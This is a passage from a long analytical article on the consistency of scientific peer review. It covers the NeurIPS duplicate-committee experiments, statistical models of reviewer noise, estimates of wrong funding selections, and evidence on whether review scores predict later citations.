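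Neither comparison is a strict test, because nobody made sure that the two groups had matching expertise. Average scores may also fail to show the benefit of having reviewers with different expertise. An editor or area chair can reject a paper because a statistician found a fatal error, however much a biologist liked it, but only after reading the reviews and judging who is right. A funder that simply ranks proposals by average score loses most of that information, and its ranking is still affected by the noise in the scores.

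## What statistical models of review scores imply for decisions

A conference may be able to estimate how consistent its decisions are without a second committee. In his post on the 2014 experiment, Price pointed out that any conference could compare how much scores vary between papers with how much they vary between reviewers of the same paper, then calculate how often two committees would disagree. This calculation needs a model of how reviewers arrive at their scores. NeurIPS 2014 is a good test of such a model because Cortes and Lawrence fitted one to the scores and had a second committee's decisions to compare it with.

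### The three-part model

NeurIPS had corrected scores for reviewers' severity since 2002, when John Platt, then an area chair, devised a method. Area chairs saw the corrected scores alongside the originals. Lawrence's post *Reviewer Calibration for NIPS* (2014) describes that year's version, the three-part sum given earlier: the paper's quality *f*, the reviewer's severity or "offset" *b*, and the reviewer's particular opinion of the paper *ε*.

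There are too many of these terms to estimate one by one. With 1,678 papers and 1,474 reviewers, about 2.5 million reviews were possible, but the conference had only about 6,000, each with a score from 1 to 10. Cortes and Lawrence instead assumed that each term follows a bell curve and estimated only how widely it varies. Two reviews of the same paper have only *f* in common, so how much their scores vary together gives the variance of *f*. Two reviews by the same person give the variance of *b* in the same way. They attributed the remaining variance to *ε*.

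| Part of the score | Variance | Share of total | Typical size in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper quality | 1.28 | 45.9% | 1.1 |
| Reviewer offset | 0.24 | 8.6% | 0.5 |
| Reviewer-specific opinion | 1.27 | 45.5% | 1.1 |

Calibration removes the offset. The other two parts have almost the same variance, so Cortes and Lawrence concluded that a calibrated score is about half objective and half subjective, and that a single review therefore has a reliability of 0.50.

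They also used the model during the conference to estimate each paper's chance of acceptance. They drew 1,000 plausible sets of calibrated scores, accepted the top papers in each, and counted how often each paper got in. A calibrated score still includes the opinions of the paper's assigned reviewers, so the estimates account for uncertainty about how harsh those reviewers were, but not for how different reviewers might have scored the paper.

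Cortes and Lawrence ran a separate simulation of 100,000 papers. They gave each paper a quality and gave two committees independent opinions of it. Quality and opinion had equal variance. Each committee accepted the papers with the highest average scores. With three reviewers per committee and the conference's 23% acceptance rate, accept precision was about 62%.

The real committees' figure was 50.6%, lower than the model's, but the experiment was so small that the plausible range extended to 64%. The decisions alone are therefore not enough to reject the model.

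### Why the real committees agreed less

The scores are a stricter test. The following check isn't in Cortes and Lawrence's paper, but it needs only their figures and the Spearman–Brown formula. If one review has a reliability of 0.50, the average of three has a reliability of

3 × 0.50 / (1 + 2 × 0.50) = 0.75

The two committees' average scores should therefore have correlated at 0.75. They correlated at 0.55, about three standard errors lower. Some papers had more than three reviewers, which makes the gap slightly wider.

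The model's 50% is the expected correlation between two single reviewers, while the 0.55 from the 2014 NeurIPS duplicate experiment is the correlation between the averages of two groups. The experiment would support the model's figure only if each committee had consisted of one person. Lawrence's 2024 slides, *Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment*, nevertheless state that the experiment "backs this up with roughly 50% correlation".

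Solving the formula for single-review reliability gives 0.29 when the correlation between committees of three is 0.55. Given the uncertainty in the correlation, the reliability could be anywhere from about 0.19 to 0.41. The estimate of 0.29 is close to the figures from grant funders, most of which lie between 0.2 and 0.35. Huang did the same calculation for NeurIPS 2021 and got 0.26 assuming four reviewers per committee, or 0.32 assuming three.

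The lower figure also predicts the decisions better. If the two committees' scores follow bell curves and correlate at 0.55, accept precision should be 49% at an acceptance rate of 23%, or 52% at the committees' actual rate of 26%. Both are close to the observed 50.6%. So the general form of the model seems sound, and the problem is the estimate of 0.50.

That estimate came from comparing reviewers on the same committee, who evidently agreed with each other more than with reviewers on the other committee. The model attributes a variance of 1.28 to quality, but if the variances are taken at face value, only about 0.94 of that was common to both committees. The other 0.34 was agreement within a single committee. Scores from two reviewers would then correlate at 0.50 if they were on the same committee and at about 0.37 if they were on different ones.

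Discussion among the reviewers is the most obvious possible explanation. Cortes and Lawrence fitted the model to scores dated 6 September 2014, three days before the decisions went out, when the authors had already replied and the reviewers had discussed the papers. As with the ICLR records, convergence within a committee would inflate the apparent reliability. To raise it from 0.29 to 0.50, each of three reviewers would have to move their score about a quarter of the way to their committee's average.

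That is a large shift, since the 9–10% fall in disagreement that Kargaran and colleagues found at ICLR would raise 0.29 only to about 0.37, less than half of the gap. Still, other evidence suggests that convergence is common. Huang cites Gao and colleagues (2019), who found that final scores at a computational linguistics conference depended largely on a reviewer's initial score and its distance from the other reviewers' scores. Identical scores from every reviewer are also more common at ICLR than Huang's own model predicts (23.7% of papers in 2020, compared with 19.2% in the model).

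Reviewers on the same committee could also resemble each other from the start. Cortes and Lawrence asked area chairs to suggest reviewers, and an area chair who assigns a paper to three people with similar training may get three similar opinions without any discussion. Some of the gap may also be chance, since the experiment is compatible with a reliability of up to 0.41. These causes can't be separated using the published figures. Refitting the model to scores from before the discussion would help, and Cortes and Lawrence kept dated copies.

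Price had allowed for much noisier reviewing from the start. His "noisy scoring" model, which he credits to Jacob Abernethy, has the same structure but no reviewer offset. Using only the number of disputed papers, he calculated that the standard deviation of scores for the same paper could be one to four times that of the papers' true quality, which corresponds to a reliability between 0.50 and 0.06. The fitted variances are at the consistent end of this range, while a reliability of 0.29 corresponds to a ratio of about 1.6.

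### Why selective venues are more arbitrary

The same model explains why the flip rate rises when a conference accepts fewer papers. On a bell curve, papers become rarer as quality increases. A paper just above a strict cutoff therefore has few papers above it and many slightly worse ones below, any of which could overtake it by drawing generous reviewers. With a looser cutoff, a larger share of the accepted papers are far enough above the line that bad luck is unlikely to get them rejected.

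The marks that area chairs recorded in 2021 can be used to test the model's predictions. The middle column below shows the flip rate predicted at each acceptance rate from the correlation of 0.586 between that year's committees, and the last column shows the figures from Beygelzimer and colleagues.

| Acceptance rate | Flip rate predicted from the correlation | Flip rate in the 2021 experiment |
|---|---|---|
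| 3.1% | 74% | 89% |
| 16.0% | 55% | 63% |
| 22.7% | 49% | 51% |
| 34.4% | 40% | 43% |

The model predicts agreement well near the actual acceptance rate but overestimates it for stricter conferences. In the top row, it predicts about 7 papers in common and the committees had 3, a difference that could be due to chance. Chairs' subjective choices of papers for talks probably also contribute, because the model assumes that committees choose by score alone.

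In the model, accept precision falls towards zero as the acceptance rate does, unless the reviewers make no errors. Langford's example of a conference that accepts a single paper is the extreme case. A venue therefore can't avoid arbitrary decisions by accepting only the very best papers, because its reviewers have the most trouble telling those apart from the next best.

A stricter conference would still accept better papers on average. With the 2021 correlation, accepted papers would average 1.0 standard deviation better than a typical submission at an acceptance rate of 22.7%, and 1.7 better at 3.1%. But the fate of an excellent paper would depend more on luck at the stricter conference, so the conference couldn't justify treating each rejection or prize as a reliable verdict on one paper.

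### What extra reviewers add

If one review has a reliability of 0.29, the model gives the following results for larger committees at an acceptance rate of 23%. Two committees choosing at random would have an accept precision of 23% and disagree on 35% of papers.

| Reviewers per committee | Committee-level correlation | Accept precision | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 36% | 30% |
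| 3 | 0.55 | 49% | 23% |
| 6 | 0.71 | 59% | 19% |
| 12 | 0.83 | 69% | 14% |

Going from one reviewer to three adds 13 percentage points to accept precision and requires two more reviews per paper. The next 10 points require three more reviews, and the 10 after that require six. The returns diminish because going from one reviewer to three removes two-thirds of the noise, while the next three reviewers remove another sixth and the six after that remove a twelfth.

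Reaching an accept precision of 80% would take more than 30 reviewers per paper. Even going from three reviewers to six would have required about 65,000 more reviews at NeurIPS in 2025, and two committees would still disagree about four in ten accepted papers.

Huang's simulation of ICLR shows a similar pattern. For 2025, it gives a disagreement rate of 30.3% with two reviewers, 26.7% with three and 24.2% with four. For the reasons given earlier, these figures are probably a little too low, but adding a third reviewer clearly reduces disagreement more than adding a fourth.

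Extra reviews would be more valuable if a conference concentrated them on papers near the cutoff, since a paper with very low scores from three reviewers is unlikely to be accepted whatever a fourth thinks. But at 0.29 the scores are too noisy for the conference to tell precisely which papers are near the cutoff, so many papers would be candidates for extra reviews.

### From reliability to wrong selections

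Accept precision compares one committee with another. A funder might care more about how many of its grants went to proposals that were not among the best. Bartoš and Martinková (2022), in *Assessing Quality of Selection Procedures*, show how to estimate this using only the reliability of the average score and the share of proposals selected.

Suppose a funder can support 20 of 100 proposals. It wants to fund the 20 best but sees only the average review scores, so it picks the 20 that score highest. Each proposal it picks wrongly displaces one it should have picked. Under the model, the correlation between true quality and the average score is the square root of the score's reliability. Bartoš and Martinková assume that quality and score jointly follow a normal distribution with that correlation, and calculate the share of proposals that fall above the cutoff, here the top 20%, on both.

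The Austrian Science Fund's review scores had a reliability of 0.50, with almost three reviews per proposal. At that reliability, scores correlate with true quality at √0.50, or 0.71, and about 11.4% of all proposals are above both cutoffs.

| Out of 100 proposals (expected) | Among the true best 20 | Not among them |
|---|---|---|
| Funded | 11.4 | 8.6 |
| Rejected | 8.6 | 71.4 |

So 8.6 of the 20 grants, or 43%, go to the wrong proposals. A lottery would get 80% wrong. At a reliability of 0.75, the usual threshold for "good", 29% of the grants would still go to the wrong proposals.

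Most of these mistakes are minor. As Bartoš and Martinková note, errors cluster near the cutoff, where the funder funds one fairly good proposal instead of another. In the example, only about 2 of the 20 funded proposals would be worse than the average submission, compared with 10 in a lottery. The 43% figure gives the same weight to funding a proposal that truly ranks 21st as to funding one that truly ranks 90th.

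The figure is also lower than the flip rate, which would be 56% for the same funder, because when two panels disagree about a proposal, one of them may be right. At a conference with a reliability of 0.29 per review, three reviewers and a 23% acceptance rate, 51% of accepted papers would flip but only 38% would fall outside the true best 23%. The NeurIPS result therefore doesn't prove that half the accepted papers should have been rejected.

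Bartoš and Martinková apply their method to several funders. For the 2,076 NIH applications mentioned earlier, with a reliability of 0.34 per review, an average of 2.79 reviews and 18% funded, they estimate that 39.7% of the funded applications should have been rejected. They call this the false positive rate, though that term more often means the share of undeserving applications that are funded. They estimate that 8.7% of the rejected applications should have been funded, a smaller share because far more applications were rejected than funded.

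The estimates for other funders range from 18%, for the NSF proposals at a selection rate of 51%, to 75%, for applications reviewed by the American Institute of Biological Sciences at a selection rate of 5%. Much of this range comes from differences in selectivity rather than in the quality of reviewing. If all funders had selected the same share, the widest gap between them would have been 30 percentage points instead of 58. These estimates are only illustrative because their inputs are averages over different fields and years, and funders often consider more than the scores.

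Bartoš and Martinková describe their result as a lower bound on the share of wrong selections, although one passage mistakenly calls it an upper bound. The calculation includes only errors that come from disagreement between reviewers. If reviewers also share mistaken judgments, the true share will be higher.

The formula gives a bound only if the rest of the model is right. When Bartoš and Martinková simulated applicants with a skewed spread of ability, in which a few were outstanding, the formula usually overestimated the errors of a very selective funder, because outstanding applicants are easier to pick out than a bell curve implies. When they simulated reviewers who differed in severity, it underestimated the errors. A particular funding round can also differ a lot from the expected figure. For the NIH data, they give a range of 33% to 47%.

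### What the models take for granted

All these calculations treat quality as a single scale. "Quality" in the model means the average score a paper would get if everyone in the reviewer pool read it, and a selection is "wrong" if it differs from the one based on that average. *Reviewer Calibration for NIPS* describes the reviewer-specific part of a score as a difference of expertise or perspective rather than an error.

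The model treats differences between reviewers' scores as noise, even when they arise because reviewers want different things. Suppose half of the reviewers care only about theory and the other half only about experiments. A paper with brilliant theory and poor experiments would get very high scores from the first half and very low scores from the second. Adding reviewers would make decisions more consistent by favouring papers that are fairly good at both. Whether that is an improvement depends on the purpose of the conference, which can't be determined from the variances.

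The second assumption is that reviewers' errors are independent, which was probably false within the 2014 committees. Shared errors also reduce the benefit of adding reviewers. If several reviewers adopt one person's opinion in a discussion, a committee of six may be little more accurate than a committee of three.

The models also assume that reviewers have no shared bias. Suppose that a quarter of the variance in the pool's average scores came from a shared bias, such as a dislike of unfamiliar methods, and the rest from merit. For the funder that supports 20% of proposals at a reliability of 0.50, the share of wrong selections would rise from 43% to 50%. The flip rate would stay at 56%, because both panels would have the same bias. With unlimited reviewers, two panels would agree on every proposal, but 29% of the grants would still go to the wrong proposals. The scores wouldn't reveal this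 bias, so detecting it requires evidence of merit that doesn't come from the reviewers.

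## Follow-up studies of whether review scores predict later impact

Citation counts are the most common outside check on reviewers' judgment. Researchers wait a few years, then see whether the submissions with better scores have been cited more. Citations have serious faults as a measure of merit, but they don't come from the review.

### NeurIPS papers after seven years

In 2021, Cortes and Lawrence looked up the citation counts of all 414 papers that NeurIPS had accepted in 2014. Because a few papers collect a large share of all citations, they used the logarithm of one plus the citation count. On this scale, going from 9 citations to 99 counts as much as going from 99 to 999. They compared these values with three averages from the reviews.

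| Average score | Correlation between the two committees | Correlation with citations (accepted papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, from 1 to 10 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Reviewer's confidence, from 1 to 5 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Potential for major impact, yes or no | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The figures in the last column have a standard error of about 0.05. The committees agreed most about quality, the main basis for their decisions, but quality scores had no detectable relationship with citations. Reviewers' direct ratings of impact predicted citations slightly better, although the committees agreed least on those ratings. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews was the best predictor.

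Cortes and Lawrence think that clear writing both makes reviewers more confident and attracts citations. A popular topic could also do both. The top confidence score was for reviewers who knew the relevant literature very well, and a popular topic has many such reviewers and many authors who might cite the paper.

The comparison somewhat disadvantages the quality score, because the conference had already used it to select the papers, which restricts its range. A sample of 414 papers is also too small to conclude that there is no correlation. Hoepner, Eshuijs and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research*, found correlations of 0.085 to 0.103 for accepted papers at NeurIPS from 2021 to 2023, and 0.12 to 0.19 at ICLR from 2018 to 2023. With more than 2,000 papers a year, the NeurIPS correlations are clearly above zero, though the researchers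 call them negligible. If scores follow a bell curve and a conference accepts the top quarter by score, a correlation of 0.09 among accepted papers corresponds to about 0.18 among all submissions.

### Whether reviewers recognise weak papers better than strong ones

Cortes and Lawrence also searched for the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014, and found 680 of them. Other venues had published 427, another 177 existed only as preprints, and 76 were online as PDFs with no sign of publication. Of the 427, at least 246 appeared in venues that Cortes and Lawrence consider top-tier, including 72 at AAAI, a large AI conference. The AAAI deadline fell six days after the NeurIPS decisions, so its committee probably accepted some of these papers with little revision. One rejected paper later received more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

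Among the rejected papers, quality scores correlated with citations at 0.22 (standard error 0.04). Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not at identifying good ones.

Range restriction explains part of the gap between the correlation of 0.22 among the rejected papers and 0.05 among the accepted ones. If the conference had accepted exactly the top quarter by score, the accepted papers' scores would have had about half the standard deviation of all the scores, and the rejected papers' scores about three-quarters. A relationship that gives a correlation of 0.22 among the rejected papers would then give 0.15 among the accepted ones, which accounts for about two-fifths of the gap. The rest is a little under two standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

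The data on rejected papers may also exaggerate how well scores predict citations. Papers that narrowly missed acceptance probably had a better chance than lower-scoring ones of getting into another prominent venue, where they would have reached more readers. So the 2014 data only weakly support the claim that reviewers are better at judging weak papers than strong ones, though the claim fits the ESA experiment, where committees agreed most about clear rejects.

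More recent data show the opposite pattern. Su, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, asked authors with several submissions to ICML 2023 to rank their own papers, then counted citations over 16 months. They compared each author's highest- and lowest-scoring papers, separately for accepted and rejected submissions.

| Average citations | Accepted: high | Accepted: low | Rejected: high | Rejected: low |
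|---|---|---|---|---|
| By final review score | 25.6 | 17.6 | 10.0 | 9.2 |
| By the author's own ranking | 27.4 | 13.8 | 12.4 | 6.4 |

Review scores hardly predicted later impact among the rejected papers. They predicted it better among the accepted papers, though even that difference could be due to chance. Su and colleagues suggest that reviewers may take less care over exact scores once a paper is below the acceptance threshold.

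Su and colleagues also conclude that authors predict citations better than reviewers do. For accepted papers, this depends on a single paper with 979 citations, which its authors ranked first but which scored lower than their other submissions. If each group contains about 280 papers, one per author, removing that paper would shrink the citation gap between higher- and lower-ranked papers from 13.5 to about 10 for the authors' rankings and widen it from 8 to about 11 for the review scores, eliminating the authors' advantage. The conclusion is more convincing for rejected papers, which don't include that paper. Authors can also influence citations, for example by promoting their favorite paper, although the study accounted for self-citations and for how early each preprint appeared.

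Reviewers also seem to have trouble recognising the best papers. *ReviewGuard* (2026) divides the 1,000 most-cited accepted papers in its dataset into ten groups by citations. Human ratings were relatively high in the fourth group, which suggests that reviewers overrated papers that later had only moderate impact.

### How far noise explains weak prediction

A score with reliability *ρ* can't have a correlation above √*ρ* with any outcome, so weak correlations might simply reflect disagreement between reviewers. To see where this limit comes from, suppose that a submission's average score *X* is the sum of *T*, the part that any set of reviewers would agree on, and an error *E* that is unrelated to the later outcome *Y*. Only *T* can then contribute to the correlation between *X* and *Y*. Since *T* accounts for a share *ρ* of the variance of *X*,

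correlation(*X*, *Y*) = √*ρ* × correlation(*T*, *Y*)

The last term can't exceed 1, which gives the limit.

At NeurIPS 2014, the committees' average scores had a reliability of 0.55, which limits their correlation with later impact to √0.55, or 0.74, across all submissions. Among the accepted papers, where scores vary less, the same model gives a limit of about 0.48. Citations are noisy too, and if luck accounted for half of their variation, the limit for accepted papers would fall to about 0.29.

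The observed correlation between quality scores and citations was 0.05, with a plausible range up to about 0.15. Disagreement between reviewers is therefore not the main reason that the scores failed to predict citations. The qualities reviewers agreed on were mostly not the ones that attract citations. If the correlation across all submissions is 0.18, even an unlimited number of reviewers per paper would raise it only to about 0.24.

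A low correlation between quality scores and citations doesn't show that the reviewers were wrong. Reviewers in 2014 were told that a paper could be technically strong but unlikely to generate follow-up research, and were asked about impact separately for that reason. A low correlation could mean that quality scores are a poor measure of impact or that citations are a poor measure of quality.

### Journal submissions followed after rejection

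The best-known study of rejected journal papers, by Siler, Lee and Bero, followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted in 2003 and 2004 to three leading medical journals. Bloom identifies the journals in *Peer review and gatekeeping* (2014) as Annals of Internal Medicine, the BMJ and The Lancet. They published 62 of the manuscripts, and another 757 appeared elsewhere. The rest could not be found or had changed too much to be recognized.

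Manuscripts with more favourable reviews generally later received more citations. But the three journals had rejected the 14 most-cited papers, and editors had turned down 12 of the top 15 without sending them to reviewers.

The base rates make these figures less shocking. The journals published only 7.6% of the manuscripts that eventually appeared in print. If they had chosen at random, they would have published about one of the top 14 on average, and would have missed all 14 about a third of the time. Of all the manuscripts, 77% were rejected without review by at least one journal, which is close to 12 in 15. So the study doesn't show that editors were biased against exceptional work, but the result is still poor for journals that try to find such work. If they had been three times as likely to accept a future top-14 paper as an average one, they would have missed all 14 only about 3% of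 the time.

Editors may also have had good reasons for some of these rejections, such as a paper that didn't suit the journal's readers. They rejected most of the 15 papers without sending them to reviewers, so the result mainly concerns editors' quick first judgments rather than peer review.

Studies in other fields also find that journals' judgments predict citations on average. In ecology, *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* compares rejected manuscripts with other papers in the journals that eventually published them, which controls for journal prestige. The rejected manuscripts received about 40% as many citations as the median paper in those journals.

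Economists often post drafts before publication, so researchers can count citations even for papers that no journal accepts. Clancy, in *What does peer review know?*, describes a study by Card and DellaVigna that used such drafts. Papers with better recommendations from reviewers were more likely to be among the 2% most cited. Even among rejected papers, those with better reviews got more citations, which is further evidence that publication in a famous journal doesn't fully explain the link between reviews and citations.

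### Two conclusions from the same NIH grants

The evidence on grants appears to conflict. Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) found that NIH review scores predict which projects succeed. In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) used most of the same data and concluded that the scores are a poor guide.

Li and Agha examined 137,215 R01 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Each had a percentile score, which ranks an application against others the same review group considered. A score of 10 means that about 10% scored better. They counted the publications that acknowledged each grant within five years, and the citations to those publications up to 2013.

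An established scientist at a famous university might get both better scores and more citations, regardless of the proposal's quality. Li and Agha therefore compared grants that the same review group considered in the same year, and adjusted for the applicant's publications, previous grants, career stage and institution. After these adjustments, a score about ten points worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer patents that built on the work. Reviewers evidently noticed something about the proposals that wasn't on the applicants' CVs.

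Fang and colleagues kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because NIH had rarely set its funding lines beyond that point. Scores explained about 1% of the variation in productivity. When used to tell more productive grants from less productive ones, scores had an AUC of 0.54, which means that the more productive of two such grants had the better score about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of zero, 17% produced no citations.

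| | Li and Agha | Fang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | All 137,215 | The 102,740 with scores of 20 or better |
| What they measured | Change in the average outcome as scores get worse | How well a score predicts one grant's outcome |
| Adjustments | Review group, year and applicant | None |
| Main result | 15% fewer citations for a score ten points worse | About 1% of variation explained |

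Both results can be true because one concerns averages and the other concerns individual grants. In Fang and colleagues' own analysis, a score ten points worse went with about 96 fewer citations on average. Citation counts varied widely across the full dataset, with a mean of 291 and a standard deviation of 574. A study of 100,000 grants can easily detect an average difference of 96, but that difference is small compared with the usual gap between two grants.

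The narrower range of scores reduces the share of variation that scores can explain, but it doesn't weaken the underlying trend. When Li and Agha kept only grants with scores of 15 or better, citations fell by 2.9% with each point that the score worsened, compared with 1.6% across all the grants.

*Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* reconciles the studies differently, suggesting that reviewers can identify the top 2% of applications but that scores between 2% and 20% carry essentially no signal. Fang and colleagues did find significantly more citations only for scores of 2 or better. However, the average difference between neighbouring percentile points is only about 10 citations, and with roughly 5,000 grants at each point, the standard error of that difference would be about 12. A steady decline could therefore easily look like no difference between neighbouring scores.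 Li and Agha also found the steepest decline among the best scores, so the signal probably weakens after the first few points, but the evidence doesn't show that it vanishes.

Fang and colleagues raise two other possible explanations for the correlation. Citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004 while NIH became more selective, so newer grants would have both better scores and more citations. Comparing grants from the same year removes this problem, and Li and Agha's result held in that comparison. NIH also tends to cut the budgets of projects it funds despite weak scores, which could make them less productive, but adjusting for grant size barely changed the estimate.

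Smaller studies have often found no link between review scores and later impact. Fang and colleagues cite two that found no correlation between scores and productivity, one covering just over 400 grant renewals at one NIH institute and the other covering 1,492 grants at another. The first could easily have missed a correlation of 0.09, the size implied by Fang and colleagues' data, but the second should probably have detected it. Guthrie and colleagues, who reviewed this literature, call peer review "at best" a weak predictor of performance.

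A correlation this weak makes the score a poor forecast of how a project will turn out for an applicant near the funding line, but an average gain of 15% in citations is worth having for a funder that supports thousands of projects. NIH may soon report review outcomes in less detail. In *Your Feedback Wanted on Proposed Changes to Reporting Peer Review Outcomes* (2026), NIH asks whether broader impact categories would be clear enough, and about relying more on written critiques. Broad categories would avoid false precision about individual applications, but very broad ones would also hide some of the average differences that Li and Agha found.

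### Disputed proposals

If reviewers disagree because a project is risky, a funder might benefit from backing some disputed projects. Barnett, Glisson and Gallo (2018), in *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?*, tested this on 227 funded applications that the American Institute of Biological Sciences had reviewed, typically with panels of ten. The researchers adjusted citations for field and year, then compared them with the average score and with two measures of disagreement, the standard deviation and the range of the scores.

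Applications with better average scores got more citations, and the model predicted about twice the normal number for those with the very best scores. Disagreement among reviewers made no detectable difference to citations. Disputed projects also did not have the more variable outcomes one would expect if they were high-risk projects that sometimes succeeded spectacularly.

The study could not test how projects that one reviewer loved and the others disliked would turn out. Only 11% of applications won funding, and the average score of such a project would have been too low. Almost all the disputed projects in the sample were ones that most reviewers liked but at least one did not. The standard deviation of an application's scores had a correlation of 0.80 with its worst score but only 0.05 with its best. To find out whether projects with a single enthusiastic reviewer do better, a funder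 would have to support some of them.

### Citations as a yardstick

Some of the correlations may be weak because citations are an imperfect measure of quality. Fields differ in size and in how often their researchers cite other work, so a mediocre paper on a fashionable topic can easily get more citations than an excellent one on a neglected topic. When Hoepner and colleagues separated ICLR 2023 papers by field, the correlation with review scores became stronger in some fields and disappeared in others. Barnett and colleagues add that scientists often say their most-cited work isn't their best.

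A more basic problem is that the decision changes the outcome. Cortes and Lawrence found a strong correlation between quality scores and citations when they combined accepted and rejected papers, but some of it was an effect of acceptance, because accepted papers came out earlier and had the conference's publicity. Grant decisions have a larger effect, since a project without money may never happen. The advantage also lasts. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* cites a competition in which applicants just above the funding line later received more than twice as much funding as those just below it, although the two groups must have been almost equally good.

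Most grant studies avoid this problem by looking only at funded projects, which leaves out the applications with the worst scores. Lindner and Nakamura (2015) argue in *Examining the Predictive Validity* that correlations between scores and citations are therefore not valid tests of NIH's peer review. This conclusion is too strong because, as Barnett and colleagues reply, better scores should still go with better results among the funded projects if reviewers can predict impact. But a weak correlation among funded projects can't show how well reviewers screened out weak applications. A funder could test that by supporting a random sample of applications across the whole range of scores.

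Citation counts can also make reviewers look more accurate than they are. The people who review papers in a field are largely the same people who later cite them, so a shared bias can give a paper both low scores and few citations.

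## Trials of ways to make reviewers agree more

Funders and conferences can respond to low agreement by training reviewers, changing how they score or meet, or handling the scores differently afterwards. How much each remedy helps depends on which kind of noise it reduces. Differences in how harshly reviewers score are the easiest to address, but removing them entirely would have reduced disagreement at the four Norwegian funders by only 1.5%.

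### Training and feedback

NIH defines each point on its nine-point scale. A 5, for example, means a strong proposal with at least one moderate weakness. In *Grant Peer Review*, Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015) tested whether an 11-minute video could teach reviewers these definitions. They recruited 75 professors of public health and randomly chose who would watch it. Everyone then tried to give the right score to four short descriptions, which repeated NIH's definitions word for word.

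Many reviewers evidently don't know what the scores officially mean, and a short video can teach them. Professors who had watched the video chose the right score 74% of the time, compared with 35% for the others. The intraclass correlation was 0.89 with the video and 0.61 without it. Experience made no detectable difference to accuracy, although the experienced reviewers had served on an average of 19 panels and considered themselves more familiar with the scale.

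However, the participants scored descriptions instead of actual proposals. The descriptions included how serious the weaknesses were, which real reviewers have to judge for themselves. The correct scores were also well spread out (2, 4, 5 and 7), which raises the intraclass correlation. Four descriptions are too few to measure that correlation precisely, and its 95% intervals were 0.71 to 0.99 with the video and 0.32 to 0.96 without it. This kind of training could help reviewers convert weaknesses into points more consistently, but it could not reduce the disagreement that comes from noticing different weaknesses.

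Hesselberg, Fostervold and colleagues (2021), in *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review*, randomly assigned 42 reviewers of real applications at the Foundation Dam to two groups. Reviewers in one group each received two individual reports comparing their scores with the whole committee's. The first came just before the 2018 reviews began, and the second came ten days before the deadline, when reviewers could still change their scores. The other group received a single report with general figures about the committee.

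| Average gap between two reviewers' scores (ten-point scale) | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual feedback | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| General feedback | 2.0 | 1.8 |

The gap shrank in both groups. It shrank by 0.17 points more with individual feedback (95% interval: 0.05 points less to 0.42 points more), so a moderate benefit is possible but not established. The trial also can't show why both groups improved, since every reviewer received some feedback and had gained a year of experience. Across all the proposals, the reliability of the average of three reviews rose from 0.33 in 2017 to 0.43 in 2018. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the reliability of a single review rose from 0.14 to 0.20, which is still very low.

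The individual reports mainly addressed how severely reviewers scored and how they used the scale. A funder with enough reviews per reviewer can correct for severity afterwards, as NeurIPS did. Hesselberg and colleagues suggest combining the reports with training on how to interpret the criteria, which might also reduce pattern noise.

### Separate scores for each criterion

The Dam reviewers already scored 13 separate criteria, including originality and feasibility, as well as giving an overall score, so separate scores are clearly not enough to produce good agreement. They could plausibly still help. Two reviewers may agree that a paper is rigorous but unoriginal, yet give it different overall scores because one cares more about originality. If they scored rigour, clarity, originality and significance separately, and the conference combined the scores using fixed weights, this source of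 pattern noise would disappear.

Fixed weights don't help when reviewers disagree about how rigorous or original the work is, and they often do. In the Marie Curie programme, two reviewers' scores on the same criterion correlated at only 0.29 to 0.37, and combining the criteria raised this to about 0.40. One reviewer's scores on different criteria were much more alike, which suggests that a general impression influenced all of them. Forscher and colleagues found that the average of three reviews was most reliable for the investigator criterion, at 0.35, and least reliable for significance.

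This evidence is indirect, because neither study compared its reviewers with a similar group who gave only an overall score. It suggests that separate scores would improve agreement slightly at best. They may be more useful for showing an area chair whether two reviewers disagree about a proof, which the chair can have someone check, or about the importance of the problem.

### Discussions and meeting formats

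If the first person to speak sways the others, a paper's acceptance depends partly on who happens to start the discussion. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, tested for this effect at ICML 2020 without telling the reviewers. They selected 1,544 papers that seemed borderline and had received differing scores. For 755 of these, chosen at random, they asked the most positive reviewer to open the online discussion and later asked the most negative one to contribute. For the other 789, they reversed the order. They asked both reviewers in each case to keep the participants similar, so that the two groups differed mainly in the order.

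Many reviewers ignored the request, but it still had a large effect on who went first. The most positive reviewer opened the discussion for 53% of the papers in the first group and 9% in the second. The conference accepted 21% of the first group and 25% of the second. Herding would have produced the opposite pattern, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.12). The 95% interval for the first group's acceptance rate runs from 8 percentage points lower than the second group's to 1 point higher. Even allowing for the ignored requests, having the most positive reviewer go first probably raises a paper's chance of acceptance by no more than about three points.

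Conferences therefore have little to gain from controlling who speaks first. But reviewers did influence one another. In both groups, they moved towards the average, which reduced the standard deviation of a paper's scores by about a fifth. If the reviewers at NeurIPS 2014 had converged that much, a true single-review reliability of 0.29 would have appeared to be about 0.45. This would explain most of the gap between 0.29 and the 0.50 that Cortes and Lawrence estimated, although reviewers may converge less on ordinary papers than on ones chosen because their scores differed.

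The order of speakers might matter more in a live panel than at ICML, where reviewers could read all the reviews before the discussion began and had time to think before they replied.

Panel members seem to agree about as closely when they meet by telephone as when they meet in person. Gallo, Carpenter and Glisson (2013), in *Teleconference versus Face-to-Face Scientific Peer Review of Grant Application*, examined about 1,600 applications to a US research programme. Its panels met in person in 2009 and 2010 and by teleconference in 2011 and 2012. The intraclass correlation of members' final scores stayed between 0.84 and 0.87. Discussions averaged 23 and 29 minutes per application in the two in-person years, and 19 and 22 minutes in the two teleconference years.

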